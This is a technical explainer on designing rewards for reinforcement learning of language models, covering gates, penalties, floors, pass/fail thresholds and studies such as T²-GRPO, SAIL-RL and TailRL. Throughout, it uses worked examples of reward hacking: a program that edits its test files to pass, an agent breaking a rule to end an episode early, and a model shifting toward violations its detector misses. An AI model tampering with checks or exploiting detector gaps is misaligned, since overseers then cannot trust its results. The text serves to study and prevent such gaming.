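Strict priority compares programs on the most important signal first and uses the next one only to break ties. The formula in the table does this because each additional passed test adds 1 to the bracket, while speed always adds less than 1. C therefore ranks below A, although C is more than four times as fast and far more readable. The formula omits readability because it would matter only between programs with the same test results and exactly the same running time. Few developers want an order this strict for anything except violations.

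Ending the episode is an option for tasks with many steps. If the software stops F as soon as it edits a test file, the tests never run and F earns nothing. But an agent that earns rewards along the way keeps what it has already earned. If it earns 0.1 for each of ten repaired bugs, it loses the remaining 0.4 if it breaks a rule after the sixth repair, and nothing if it waits until after the tenth. If each step also subtracts 0.02, an agent that is stuck with 30 steps left can avoid losing 0.6 by breaking a rule to end the episode. Ending the episode therefore needs a separate penalty whenever the rewards for the remaining steps could add up to less than zero.

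### Which failures deserve a gate

A gate makes sense if the developer would not accept the failure in exchange for any improvement on other measures, and if the software can detect the failure reliably. Editing the tests meets both conditions, because no gain in speed makes up for a meaningless test result, and comparing the test files before and after the attempt shows whether they changed.

This developer would give up one passing test to save 200 ms, so failing one test in ten doesn't meet the first condition. A readability rating of 1 might describe code that nobody should accept, but a language model judge could give the same program a 2 another time, so the rating doesn't meet the second condition. A gate would turn that small difference into the loss of the whole reward. A cut-off on a graded measurement also discards information, as the next section explains.

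Developers can often remove the opportunity for a violation. If the grader runs its own clean copy of the tests, editing the test files has no effect, and F is scored on the code it wrote. The gate is then needed only for violations the developer can't prevent.

### Choosing the floor

A gate that multiplies the reward by zero gives every failed output a score of 0, which is low enough only if all well-formed attempts score above 0. The correctness reward in Liu and colleagues' tool-calling experiment runs from −3 to 3. Suppose a developer added a gate that gave 0 to any output in the wrong format. If three well-formed attempts in a group earn −2, −1 and −1 and a malformed one gets 0, their advantages are −1.41, 0, 0 and +1.41, in that order. Training would teach the model to break the format whenever the task is hard. If the gate gave −4 instead, the malformed attempt's advantage would be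 −1.63, and the two best well-formed attempts would get +0.82 each.

The same problem arises with z-scores, which are negative for every below-average attempt. Setting a violator's z-score to zero makes it average.

The floor also has to be lower than the reward for an honest attempt that fails completely. If a wrong answer and a detected violation both earn 0, a model that can't solve the problem loses no reward by trying to cheat, and it gains reward if the detector misses the violation.

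Setting the floor much lower than that has a drawback. These are the GRPO advantages of the six programs when F gets a floor of 0, −1 or −10.

| Floor | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.71 | +0.90 | +1.05 | −0.12 | −0.83 | −1.70 |
| −1 | +0.61 | +0.70 | +0.77 | +0.19 | −0.16 | −2.12 |
| −10 | +0.48 | +0.49 | +0.50 | +0.41 | +0.35 | −2.23 |

With the floor at −10, the model learns to write more programs like E, which does nothing, almost as strongly as it learns to write more like C. F's advantage has hardly changed from the row above, because an advantage in a group of six can't go below −2.24. A floor slightly below the worst honest reward keeps most of the distinctions among honest attempts.

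A gate gives no training signal when every rollout in a group violates the rule, because every reward equals the floor, whatever its value, and every advantage is zero. If 90% of a model's attempts break the rule, 43% of its groups of eight will contain only violations. A penalty does worse in these groups. Subtracting the same amount from every reward leaves the advantages unchanged, so GRPO reinforces the violations that score best on the other signals. A gate works best when the model already avoids the violation much of the time, so a developer may need to train the model on examples of acceptable behaviour first.

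### How large a penalty has to be

A penalty must outweigh everything the model can gain by violating the rule more often. Suppose a habit raises the reward from the other signals by 0.1 per attempt but adds one violation per thousand attempts. The added violations reduce the average reward by 0.001 times the penalty, so the penalty must exceed 100 for the habit to lower the total reward.

Such a penalty almost erases the effect of the other signals in any group where it applies. If four of eight rollouts earn 0.9 and four earn 0.8, their advantages are +1 and −1. When one rollout receives a penalty of 100, the group's standard deviation rises from 0.05 to about 33. A reward difference of 0.1 between unpenalized rollouts then becomes an advantage difference of 0.003, down from 2.

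The penalty of 100 doesn't even stop the habit. If the four rollouts at 0.9 are the ones with the habit, then in 99.6% of such groups none of them violates the rule, and each gets an advantage of +1. In the remaining 0.4%, one violates it and gets −2.65, while the others get about +0.38. On average, a rollout with the habit has an advantage of about +0.99, so training strengthens the habit. A penalty of a million would give the same result, because the violator would still get −2.65.

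Skipping the division by the standard deviation restores the intended trade-off, but the violator's advantage is then about −87, compared with the usual ±0.05 in these groups. A single rare violation would produce an update more than a thousand times the normal size.

A gate doesn't solve the problem of rare violations either. Multiplying by zero removes the reward a violating attempt would have earned, which is at most 1. A habit that raises the violation rate by 0.001 therefore loses at most 0.001 in average reward, so if it gains 0.1 otherwise, it still increases the average reward substantially. A developer who needs to keep the violation rate below a stated level has to limit the rate itself, as discussed later.

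### Gates before and after normalisation

When each signal is normalised separately, as in GDPO, a violation flag becomes one z-score among several. Suppose $v$ is a fourth signal for the six programs, and all four signals have equal weight. F gets −2.24 for tampering and a total of +1.61 for its tests, speed and readability, so its advantage is −0.62 before GDPO's batch step. A's total is −1.74. Training would therefore push the model away from A, which is slow but honest, almost three times as hard as from F.

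If D had also edited its test files and kept the same scores, two of the six programs would have the violation. Each would then get −1.41 for it, and F's total would rise to +0.20, so the model would learn to tamper with test files.

Song, Wu and colleagues (2026) raise this objection to using GDPO for safety rules in *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?*. They trained a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model to talk to simulated dementia patients, sampling ten conversations for each scenario. A larger model checked each conversation for four kinds of violation, such as agreeing to a patient's dangerous plan or pressuring a patient already in distress. They argue that under GDPO, a conversation that gets full marks for the care goal but breaks a safety rule could receive a higher advantage than a safe conversation with a lower goal score.

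Their method, T²-GRPO, applies the veto after normalisation:

$$A = \begin{cases} A^{\text{perf}} & \text{if the conversation is safe} \\ -\lambda & \text{if it contains a violation} \end{cases}$$

$A^{\text{perf}}$ adds up five signals. Three describe the whole conversation, and two measure whether each of the caregiver's turns reduced the patient's distress and resistance. The method first converts each signal to evenly spaced ranks from −1 for the worst to +1 for the best, so $A^{\text{perf}}$ lies between −5 and +5. With $\lambda = 16$, a conversation with a violation always gets a lower advantage than any safe one.

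The fixed −16 applies even when all ten conversations contain a violation, so it still pushes the model away from all of them, but it gives the model no example of better behavior. In mixed groups, the safe conversations are still ranked against the unsafe ones, so an unsafe conversation that scores well lowers the advantages of the safe ones.

The table shows the results on 200 new scenarios, judged by a model from another company.

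| Method | Conversations with violations | Caregiving quality (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| GDPO | 7.6% | 0.74 |
| GDPO with the veto | 2.8% | 0.72 |
| Ranks and rewards for each turn, no veto | 6.8% | 0.82 |
| Ranks and rewards for each turn, with the veto | 2.1% | 0.82 |

The veto removed more than 60% of the violations in both comparisons. On its own, it slightly lowered the quality of care, which Song and colleagues attribute to the model becoming more cautious.

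They also trained a model using ordinary GRPO with a safety penalty inside the summed reward, and 11.5% of its conversations contained violations. That penalty was only 5, while the three scores for the whole conversation could add up to 20. The difference between 11.5% and 2.1% is therefore due to the size of the penalty and other changes in the method, as well as where the veto was applied. With GDPO, a larger weight on the normalised safety signal might have achieved part of the same reduction, but none of the runs in the comparison tested this.

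Multiplying by zero after normalisation leaves the violation unpunished, unlike the −16. *FACES* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does this with badly formatted answers when training a model for emotional support conversations. The method gives each part of an answer its own advantage, and it can't locate the parts if the format is wrong. An earlier stage of training had already rewarded the model for using the right format. A developer who skipped that stage would have no signal against malformed answers.

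### A length limit that counts only for correct answers

Liu and colleagues compared a lower weight with a gate when they trained DeepSeek-R1-7B, a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, on 40,000 competition maths problems. One reward signal was 1 for a correct answer, and the other was 1 for an answer of at most 4,000 tokens. Keeping an answer short is much easier than solving the problem. A smaller model in the same experiment earned the full length reward within about 100 steps, while its correctness fell.

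Lowering the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 hardly changed the 7B model's behaviour. On problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, the share of over-length answers shifted by at most 1.3 percentage points with either GRPO or GDPO. The share rose clearly only at a weight of 0.25.

They then kept the weight at 1 and gave the length reward only to correct answers. The table shows the results on AIME.

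| Training | Accuracy | Answers over 4,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| GRPO, length reward for all answers | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| GRPO, length reward only if correct | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| GDPO, length reward for all answers | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| GDPO, length reward only if correct | 57.7% | 12.3% |

Without the hard failure condition, GDPO shortened nearly every answer but left the model less accurate than before training. Adding the condition raised accuracy above the starting level, and about one answer in eight ran past 4,000 tokens. For GRPO, the condition recovered only part of the lost accuracy.

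The gain was smaller on the other tests. With GDPO, the condition raised accuracy from 84.0% to 85.9% on AMC, another competition, and from 59.7% to 60.8% on Olympiad problems. It made no difference on the MATH collection and lowered accuracy from 53.8% to 53.4% on Minerva. The AIME set has only 30 problems, with 16 answers to each, so a gain of 4.6 percentage points is about 22 more correct answers out of 480.

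The condition also increases how much correctness adds to a short answer's reward. When every short answer earns the length reward, a correct one earns 2 and a wrong one earns 1. With the condition, they earn 2 and 0, so the difference doubles. This may explain part of the improvement. However, lowering the weight on length also makes correctness relatively more important, and doing so had little effect until the ratio reached four to one.

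Once the gate was in place, lowering the weight from 1 to 0.25 steadily increased the share of over-length answers on AIME and MATH for both methods, as expected. It therefore makes sense to add the gate first and then use the weight for fine adjustment.

### Products compared with sums

Shu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *SAIL-RL*, tested multiplication directly when training a model that answers questions about images. The model first decides whether a question needs step-by-step reasoning, then answers it. The reward is

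$$R = 0.9 \times (J \times H \times C) + 0.1 \times F$$

where $J$ is 1 if the model made the right decision about reasoning, $C$ scores the answer's correctness and $F$ scores the format. $H$ is the average of three yes/no checks of the reasoning, for logic, factual support and consistency with the answer.

They describe the product as a logical AND with zero tolerance. That is true of $J$, but reasoning that fails one of the three checks still gets two-thirds of the product. The format score is outside the product, so an answer that fails everything else can still earn 0.1.

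| Combination of J, H and C | MathVision | LogicVista | MMMU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 46.1 | 60.7 | 63.8 |
| Product | 49.4 | 63.8 | 66.1 |

The product scores 2.3 to 3.3 points higher, while changing the weights of the three reasoning checks moved these scores by at most 0.5 points.

The average is a weak baseline, though. It gives a wrong answer 0.67 if the decision and the reasoning look good, and a correct answer only 0.33 if both look bad. A model that Shu and colleagues trained on correctness alone scored 47.3 on MathVision and 61.4 on LogicVista, higher than the model trained on the average. Adding the two other signals at equal weight was therefore worse than leaving them out. A sum that gave most of the weight to the answer would have better tested whether multiplication is necessary.

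The emotional support model shows how to multiply some signals and average others. Ren and colleagues score each reply on how well it reads the image, the user's emotion and the user's situation, on its choice of support strategy, and on the quality of the final response. If the format is valid, the reward is

$$R = \frac{\text{image} + \text{emotion} + \text{situation}}{3} \times \text{strategy} \times \text{response}$$

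All scores run from 0 to 1. Each of the first three gives partial evidence about the user's state, and averaging them limits the harm from one noisy score. A reply that reflects a perfect understanding of the user but handles the conversation badly still gets a low reward.

Before looking at training, they applied several reward formulas to the same 1,829 replies and examined the top quarter (457 replies) under each. They called a reply a critical failure if its strategy or response score was in the lowest quarter of all replies. The top quarter included 11 critical failures (2.4%) under a plain average and none under the gated formula, the geometric mean or the minimum. The gated formula's top quarter also had the highest average strategy and response scores.

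However, GRPO compares replies to the same prompt, and the gate made much less difference in that comparison. A reply with a critical failure received the highest advantage in 14.9% of groups under the average and in 11.1% under the gated formula. If all five replies to a prompt are poor, multiplication lowers all their rewards, but the comparison within the group cancels most of that reduction, and one of the replies still ranks first.

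The gated formula had a modest effect on the trained model. Without it, an automatic measure of empathy worsened from 0.364 to 0.406 (lower is better), two measures of similarity in meaning to the reference replies fell slightly, and one measure of word overlap improved slightly.

Their training method also gives a low-reward reply some credit for its good parts. It multiplies positive advantages by a factor that ranges from 0.1, for a reply with zero reward, to 1, for the best reply in the group, and leaves negative advantages unchanged. On the validation set, a judge model rated the resulting replies 4.01 out of 5 on average. The average fell to 3.95 with a minimum factor of 0, and to 3.86 with a minimum of 1, which switches this part of the gate off.

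### Gated rewards in use

OpenAI used a product of two scores in the safety training of GPT-5. As Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe it, one model rates an answer's helpfulness $h$ and another rates its safety $s$, both from 0 to 1. The reward is

$$r = h \times s$$

A severe or definite violation of the content policy gets a safety score of 0, which makes the reward 0 however helpful the answer is. Borderline and minor violations get scores between 0 and 1, so the formula acts as a hard gate only when the safety score is 0. For example, a fully helpful answer with a safety score of 0.5 earns 0.5, more than a perfectly safe answer with a helpfulness score of 0.4.

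The formula gives 0 to both dangerous answers and safe but useless ones. If every refusal were useless, the model would lose no reward by answering a dangerous request. The definition of helpfulness avoids this by also counting a refusal as helpful if it explains the reason and offers safe alternatives. An honest response can therefore earn more than 0 even when the model can't do what the user asked.

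Yuan and colleagues used about 9,000 ChatGPT prompts to compare two models that differed only in their safety training. One learned to either comply or refuse, and the other trained on the product of the two scores. The second model gave safer answers to requests that could serve harmless or harmful purposes, and was about as safe on openly malicious ones. The new approach also changed the training examples and the content policy, so this result supports the approach as a whole. It doesn't show how the product would compare with a weighted sum of the same scores.

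The Gate component in OpenEnv returns 0 if a score is below a threshold and otherwise returns the score unchanged. A second component, Sequential, runs several checks in order and returns 0 as soon as one of them does, skipping the rest. This saves money if a later check uses a language model judge. In the guide's example, code must compile and pass at least half of its tests before the weighted sum of tests and style applies. Of the six programs, this rule would reject D and E but not F, whose edited tests all pass.

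The gate also has to come before the weighted sum in Sequential to block the other scores. Another example in the guide puts the compilation gate inside the sum, with weights of 0.2 for the gate, 0.5 for tests and 0.3 for style. There, failing the gate only loses the program 0.2, so a program that doesn't compile passes no tests but can still earn 0.3 for tidy formatting.

Gate also has a fixed floor of zero. If honest attempts can score zero or less, the developer needs a custom component that returns a lower value.

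### When the detector is wrong

A gate amplifies the effect of a detector's mistakes. If one of eight equally good honest rollouts sets off a false alarm, that rollout gets an advantage of −2.65 and the other seven get +0.38 each. At a false alarm rate of 5%, 34% of groups of eight honest rollouts contain at least one false alarm.

Most of a detector's flags can be false even when it looks accurate. Suppose 1% of attempts break a rule and the detector catches 95% of them, but also flags 5% of honest attempts. Out of 1,000 attempts, it flags about 10 violations and 50 honest attempts, so only about one flag in six is correct. That share falls further as training makes detectable violations rarer.

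Random false alarms mainly add noise, but systematic ones train the model to avoid whatever triggers them. If a detector flags every program that opens a file in the test folder, it will also flag programs that only read the tests to find out what the code should do, and the model will learn to stop reading the tests.

Missed violations cause the opposite problem. On the harder task described earlier, an honest attempt earns about 0.25, while a program that tampers with its tests earns about 0.96 if the detector misses it. With a floor of 0, tampering has the higher average reward if the detector misses more than 26% of cases. A floor of −1 raises that limit to 64%, but it also means that each false alarm takes more reward away from an honest attempt.

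A detector can have a low overall miss rate and still almost never catch one kind of violation. Training makes the kinds it catches rarer, but attempts with the missed kind still earn full reward, so the model shifts towards that kind. The detected violation rate may fall to nearly zero while the true rate rises. Only checks outside the reward, such as having people read a sample of the highest-scoring attempts, can reveal this.

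Ren and colleagues have their judge rate each reply using three differently worded prompts, then average the ratings. The strategy score therefore reaches zero, and cancels the reward, only if all three ratings are the lowest possible. This prevents a single harsh rating from vetoing a good reply, but it also means a bad reply escapes the veto if just one rating is lenient.

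## What a pass/fail threshold discards and how that affects learning

A gate requires a yes-or-no result, which developers often get by applying a fixed threshold to a graded measurement. For code, a common rule counts a program as successful only if it passes all its tests. Of the six programs, we exclude F because it edited its tests. Under this rule, A and B get a reward of 1, while C, D and E get 0. The reward doesn't distinguish A, which takes 400 ms, from B, which takes 120 ms, or C, which passes nine of its ten tests, from E, which passes none.

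| Program | Tests passed | Advantage from the share of tests passed | Advantage from "all tests pass" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 of 10 | +0.85 | +1.22 |
| B | 10 of 10 | +0.85 | +1.22 |
| C | 9 of 10 | +0.60 | −0.82 |
| D | 4 of 10 | −0.65 | −0.82 |
| E | 0 of 10 | −1.66 | −0.82 |

The threshold turns C's advantage from positive to negative, so training pushes the model away from C exactly as strongly as from the empty program. A developer who can't use a program that fails a test might accept this. But a model that mostly writes programs like E would probably have to write some like C before it could write any like B, and this reward doesn't push it in that direction.

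### How much information a cut removes

The number of tests a program passed determines whether it passed them all, but that number can't be recovered from a fail verdict. The general rule is information theory's data-processing inequality: a result calculated from a score can't contain more information about the attempt than the score does. It can contain just as much if the differences it drops were irrelevant.

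A count from 0 to 10 has eleven possible values and carries up to 3.5 bits of information. A pass/fail result carries at most one bit, and only if half of all attempts pass. If 1% pass, it carries 0.08 bits on average, because the result is nearly always "fail".

A count of bits includes every difference, useful or not. A more specific measure is how precisely the results estimate the model's average performance. Suppose its scores follow a normal distribution with mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$. The average score over $n$ independent attempts estimates $m$ with variance $s^2/n$.

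With pass/fail results, a developer can only measure the pass rate $p$ and work back to $m$. Let the cut lie $z$ standard deviations above the mean. Then $p = 1 - \Phi(z)$, where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below $z$. The height of the bell curve at that point is $\varphi(z) = e^{-z^2/2}/\sqrt{2\pi}$. If $m$ rises by a small amount $d$, the curve slides past the cut and $p$ rises by about $\varphi(z)\,d/s$. An error in $p$ therefore becomes an error in $m$ that is $s/\varphi(z)$ times as large. The measured pass rate has variance $p(1-p)/n$, so the estimate of $m$ has variance

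$$\frac{s^2}{n}\times\frac{p(1-p)}{\varphi(z)^2}.$$

Dividing $s^2/n$ by this variance gives the share of the information about the mean that survives the cut:

$$\frac{\varphi(z)^2}{\Phi(z)\,(1-\Phi(z))}$$

The formula gives the same result for a cut above the mean as for one equally far below it.

| Distance of the cut from the mean | Information that survives | Pass/fail results needed to match 100 scores |
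|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64% | 157 |
| 1 standard deviation | 44% | 228 |
| 2 standard deviations | 13% | 763 |
| 3 standard deviations | 1.5% | about 6,860 |

Even the best-placed pass/fail threshold discards more than a third of the information in the score. A threshold far from the mean score discards nearly all of it, because almost every attempt gets the same result.

The derivation assumes that the developer fixes the cut in advance and knows the spread $s$. The pass rate can't determine the mean without $s$. For example, a pass rate of 84% puts the mean one standard deviation above the cut, but a standard deviation could be 2 points or 20.

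Real scores are often not normally distributed, and the test counts of the six programs certainly aren't. *The effect of dichotomization of skewed adjustment covariates* found that splitting skewed patient measurements at a threshold in clinical trials has a similar effect on efficiency to splitting normal ones. For data with a long upper tail, though, the best threshold was at about the 67th percentile rather than the median. A pass/fail score can even work better than the full score if the measurement is reliable only at one extreme, as *Asymmetrical reliability of the Alda score favours a dichotomous representation* found for a rating of how well patients respond to lithium.

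### What statisticians found

Statisticians call this practice dichotomisation and have objected to it for decades. Cohen (1983), in *The Cost of Dichotomization*, considered two normally distributed variables, one of which partly predicts the other. Cutting one of them at its mean loses as much statistical power as discarding 38% of the cases, and cutting both loses as much as discarding 60%. The losses grow as the cut moves away from the mean. The abstract gives 0.647 as the share of explained variance that remains after one cut. This is probably a misprint for 0.637 (2/π), because the abstract's figure for two cuts, 0.405, is the square of 2/π. Fedorov and colleagues gave the 2/π figure for one cut in 2009.

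Cohen's calculation applies to GRPO more directly than the estimate of a mean does. Suppose a habit, such as checking for empty input, tends to raise a program's score slightly. GRPO rescales the rewards in each group to a standard deviation of 1, so in a large group the average push towards the habit is proportional to the habit's correlation with the reward. A pass/fail threshold at the mean reduces that correlation to about 80% of its value (the square root of 0.64). A threshold one standard deviation from the mean reduces it to 66%, and one two standard deviations away to 36%. The random part of the update stays about the same size, so training takes more rollouts to pick out the habit.

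Researchers don't always collect enough extra cases to make up for the information a threshold discards. *The stupidity, the criminal vandalism, the wanton destruction of information* (2026) reports on 21,435 randomised medical trials, of which 66% had a yes/no outcome and the rest a numerical one. The trials with yes/no outcomes had more participants on average, but also larger standard errors and fewer statistically significant results. This compares different trials, and some yes/no outcomes, such as death, have no graded version, so the gap doesn't directly measure the loss from using a threshold.

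Using the data to pick an "optimal" threshold also leads to serious bias, as Royston, Altman and Sauerbrei warned in *Statistics in Medicine* in 2006. A developer who tries several thresholds and keeps the one with the best evaluation score runs a similar risk, and should check that threshold on fresh problems.

### Groups that give no signal

In GRPO, a cut can also remove the signal from a whole group, by giving every rollout the same reward. When each of $G$ rollouts passes independently with probability $p$, this happens with probability

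$$p^G + (1-p)^G.$$

The table gives this probability for groups of eight. The last column shows the average absolute advantage, counting no-signal groups as zero.

| Pass rate on the prompt | No-signal groups | Average size of an advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 1% or 99% | 92% | 0.05 |
| 5% or 95% | 66% | 0.23 |
| 10% or 90% | 43% | 0.42 |
| 20% or 80% | 17% | 0.67 |
| 50% | 0.8% | 0.93 |

Learning therefore concentrates on prompts of medium difficulty. A prompt the model solves half the time produces advantages about eighteen times as large, on average, as one it solves 1% of the time. Dividing advantages by the standard deviation narrows this gap but doesn't close it. After the division, a single success in a group of eight gets the largest possible advantage, but at a 1% pass rate a developer has to sample 13 groups on average, or 104 rollouts, to get one group with any signal.

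Larger groups are more likely to include a rare success, but they take more compute. At a pass rate of 1%, the share of groups with no signal falls from 92% with 8 rollouts to 85% with 16 and 53% with 64. A 95% chance of at least one success takes about 300 rollouts.

As the model improves, prompts it has mastered stop being useful, and harder ones become useful once it starts to solve them occasionally. A prompt the model never solves contributes nothing directly, although progress on related prompts may eventually enable the model to solve it.

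A graded score can still rank a group of attempts that all fail. Shen, Xu and colleagues (2025) argue this in *BOW*, where they train a model to reason about the next word of a text. After reading that a dehydrated marathon runner grabbed a bottle of something, the model might reason that the next word names a drink. An exact-match reward gives zero to every wrong guess. Their reward is the probability that a second model assigns to the correct word after reading only the reasoning, so narrowing the options to drinks can earn partial credit. Shen and colleagues present the argument as informal and don't claim that graded rewards are always better. Their reward also has a cutoff: reasoning earns nothing if the correct word isn't among the second model's 100 most likely words.

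### Once the model clears the threshold

A pass/fail threshold provides little training signal once nearly all attempts pass. Suppose a program passes if it runs in less than 100 ms, and the run times of the model's programs are normally distributed with a mean of 100 ms and a standard deviation of 20 ms. Half of the programs pass. If training compares programs in groups of eight, a group gives no signal when all eight pass or all eight fail, which happens less than 1% of the time. If training then lowers the mean to 60 ms and the standard deviation stays the same, 97.7% of programs pass, and 83% of groups give no signal because they contain only passes.

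In the other 17%, the occasional slow program gets a large negative advantage, so training still discourages times above 100 ms. But a program that takes 20 ms gets the same reward as one that takes 95 ms. This is a good place for learning to stop if users can't notice the difference. If they can, the model will learn to meet the 100 ms target, but the reward won't encourage it to write even faster programs.

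### Several gates at once

Each additional gate lowers the pass rate, so several checks of medium difficulty can combine into one hard check. Suppose a rollout must pass five independent checks, each with a 60% pass rate. With only one of these checks, fewer than 2% of groups of eight rollouts would provide no signal. With all five, only $0.6^5$ = 7.8% of rollouts pass, and 52% of groups contain no success.

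The combined result also hides how close an attempt came to passing. Of the attempts that fail, 28% pass four of the five checks and 1% pass none, but all receive the same reward. If the reward were the number of checks passed, all eight rollouts would receive the same reward in only about one group in 4,300. However, counting lets a pass on one check make up for a failure on another, which a gate is meant to prevent.

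Real checks are seldom independent. If the same attempts passed all five, the combined pass rate would stay at 60%. If passing one check made passing another less likely, as might happen with a length limit and a requirement for detailed explanations, the combined rate could fall well below 7.8%. A developer can't tell from the separate pass rates which case applies, and so has to measure how often attempts pass all five checks.

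Requiring all tests to pass applies one gate per test. If a program has ten independent tests and each passes 80% of the time, 10.7% of programs pass them all, and 40% of groups of eight programs give no signal because none pass. Tests of one program tend to fail together because they run the same code, so the real share of groups without a signal is lower.

### A graded score as an average of thresholds

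Ramasubramanian, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, build a training method on an identity that connects graded and pass/fail rewards. For a reward $r$ between 0 and 1,

$$\text{average reward} = \int_0^1 P(r > \tau)\,d\tau,$$

where $P(r > \tau)$ is the share of attempts that score above the threshold $\tau$. The average reward is thus the average of the pass rates over all possible thresholds.

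The mean score of programs A to E equals their pass rate averaged over all thresholds from 0 to 1. Their scores, the shares of tests they pass, are 1, 1, 0.9, 0.4 and 0, with a mean of 0.66. The pass rate is the share of programs that score above the threshold. It is 0.8 for thresholds below 0.4, 0.6 for thresholds from 0.4 up to 0.9, and 0.4 for thresholds from 0.9 up to 1. Weighting each pass rate by the width of its range gives 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.66.

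Training on the graded score therefore amounts to training on every threshold at once with equal weight, whereas a pass/fail reward puts all the weight on one threshold. Rescaling the graded score nonlinearly falls between these extremes, because it shifts weight from some thresholds to others. For example, the saturating speed score gives full marks to any time of 100 ms or less, so thresholds below 100 ms get no weight.

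### Cutting the reward for locating objects

Ramasubramanian and colleagues tested the effect of a single threshold on a task where the model draws a box around an object in a photograph. The graded reward is the overlap between the predicted box and the true one, which is the area they share divided by the total area they cover. It is 1 for a perfect box and 0 for a complete miss. The researchers trained one model on the overlap itself, one on a reward of 1 for any overlap above 0.5, and one on a reward of 1 for any overlap above 0.75.

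The table shows the approximate share of test images on which each model's most likely box met three criteria.

| Training reward | Overlap above 0.5 | Overlap above 0.75 | Overlap above 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full overlap score | 0.78 | 0.63 | 0.39 |
| Pass/fail at 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.63 | 0.24 |
| Pass/fail at 0.5 | 0.78 | 0.30 | 0.02 |

Neither threshold reduced performance at its own level of overlap, but both reduced it a lot at higher levels. The model trained with a threshold of 0.5 almost never drew a nearly perfect box, because a box with an overlap of 0.55 received the same reward as one with 0.95. Training with the 0.75 threshold did no harm at the 0.5 level, so 0.75 was the better of the two in this test. That might not hold for a model that rarely reaches 0.75 at the start, because few groups would give it any signal.

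The experiment used 16, 64, 256 and 1,024 rollouts per image. At the stricter criteria, the model trained on the full score kept improving with more rollouts, while the pass/fail versions levelled off. More rollouts can't make up for the lost information, because the developer wants better boxes above the threshold and a pass/fail reward scores all of those boxes the same. In the normal-distribution formula, by contrast, 157 pass/fail results can replace 100 scores because both are used to estimate the same mean.

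The first of these three models used the new method, TailRL, and the other two used MaxRL, an earlier method that is the special case of TailRL for pass/fail rewards. The comparison is therefore a fair test of the threshold's effect, but it doesn't measure how much the same threshold would hurt performance under GRPO. A graded score also wasn't enough on its own. GRPO with the full overlap score and 1,024 rollouts per image did worse than TailRL with 16.

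### More weight on levels the model rarely reaches

TailRL replaces the average pass rate with the average logarithm of the pass rate:

$$\int_0^1 \log P(r > \tau)\,d\tau$$

On a logarithmic scale, raising a pass rate from 1% to 2% counts as much as raising another from 50% to 100%. Each threshold's effect on the training update is divided by its pass rate, so the thresholds that the model seldom reaches are weighted most heavily.

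In practice, the method changes only how training turns a group's rewards into advantages. It divides the credit for each stretch of the reward scale equally among the rollouts that got past it. For programs A to E:

1. Four programs share the stretch from 0 to 0.4, so each gets 0.1.
2. A, B and C share the stretch from 0.4 to 0.9 and get 0.167 each.
3. A and B share the last 0.1 and get 0.05 each.

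The totals are 0.317 for A and B, 0.267 for C, 0.1 for D and 0 for E. Subtracting their mean of 0.2 gives advantages of +0.117 for A and B, +0.067 for C, −0.1 for D and −0.2 for E. C still gets a positive advantage, unlike under "all tests pass". If B alone had passed the tenth test, it would have received the full 0.1 for that test.

The method can't rescue a no-signal group, but it helps when a group contains differences and good attempts are rare.

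In one maze task, half the reward was for progress towards the exit and half was for a short path. The weakest starting model found a shortest path in 0.012% of attempts. If the reward had counted only shortest paths, and all mazes had been equally hard, 99.8% of groups of 16 attempts would have contained no success. With 256 mazes per training step, about one group every two steps would have provided a learning signal. Even with the graded reward, GRPO didn't learn reliably from the weakest starting models, whereas TailRL did. The two methods performed similarly when the starting model found shortest paths more often.

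In another test, a Qwen model with 1.7 billion parameters rewrote slow C++ programs to make them faster. The reward was 0 for an incorrect program and equal to the speed-up for a correct one, so copying the original earned 1. Before training, 74.4% of the rewrites were incorrect, 23.5% were correct but no faster, and 2.1% were correct and faster. When trained with GRPO, the model learned to copy the original. More than 98% of its programs were correct, and their average reward was just below 1. When trained with TailRL, it wrote more incorrect programs, but the average reward was 2.92.

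GRPO is designed to raise the average reward, so copying was a poor result by that measure. It probably has the same cause as the brevity shortcut, since copying succeeds almost every time and most real rewrites fail. A graded speed reward didn't prevent this, because the correctness gate still gave three-quarters of the early attempts a reward of zero.

The benefit of TailRL also depends on how many attempts the model gets when people use it. When Ramasubramanian and colleagues trained models with 3 and 7 billion parameters to click on the right part of a screenshot, TailRL was about as accurate on a single attempt as RLOO, a method similar to GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation. TailRL did clearly better only when the model had several attempts and needed just one correct click.

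## Choosing pass/fail or graded scores, and learning from failed attempts

Some models have learned more from yes/no scores than from graded ones, even though applying a cut-off to a score can't add information. One reason is that GRPO enlarges small differences between scores, including those that are only noise. Another is that a judge may answer a yes/no question more reliably than it can place an attempt on a scale.

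### When small differences are mostly noise

Suppose a judge model rates four equally good answers at 0.78, 0.80, 0.82 and 0.84. GRPO divides by their standard deviation of 0.022 and produces advantages of −1.34, −0.45, +0.45 and +1.34, all from noise. With a pass/fail cutoff at 0.5, all four answers pass and the group has no effect on training. This works only when the cutoff is far from the scores, since a cutoff at 0.81 would turn the same noise into advantages of −1 and +1.

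Shu and colleagues trained their model on questions about images and tested the effect of making the judge's task easier. In one version, the judge scored the model's reasoning anywhere from 0 to 1. In the other, it could only give a 0 or a 1.

| Judge's scores | MathVision | LogicVista | MMMU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anywhere from 0 to 1 | 47.5 | 59.4 | 62.8 |
| Only 0 or 1 | 49.6 | 63.8 | 66.1 |

Compared with training on correct answers alone, the graded judge scores raised results by 0.2 points on MathVision and lowered them by 2.0 on LogicVista. The choice of judge mattered less. With yes/no scores, replacing Gemini 2.5 Pro with a much smaller open model lowered results by only 1.0 to 1.2 points.

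Shu and colleagues think that current models can't reliably tell a reasoning quality of 0.7 from one of 0.8, and that this noise destabilises training. That is plausible, but the comparison doesn't measure how consistently the judge scored, and the results have no error bars. The yes/no version also averages three checks, so its reasoning score has four levels rather than a single pass/fail. The result supports splitting a vague judgement into several yes/no questions more than reducing everything to one verdict.

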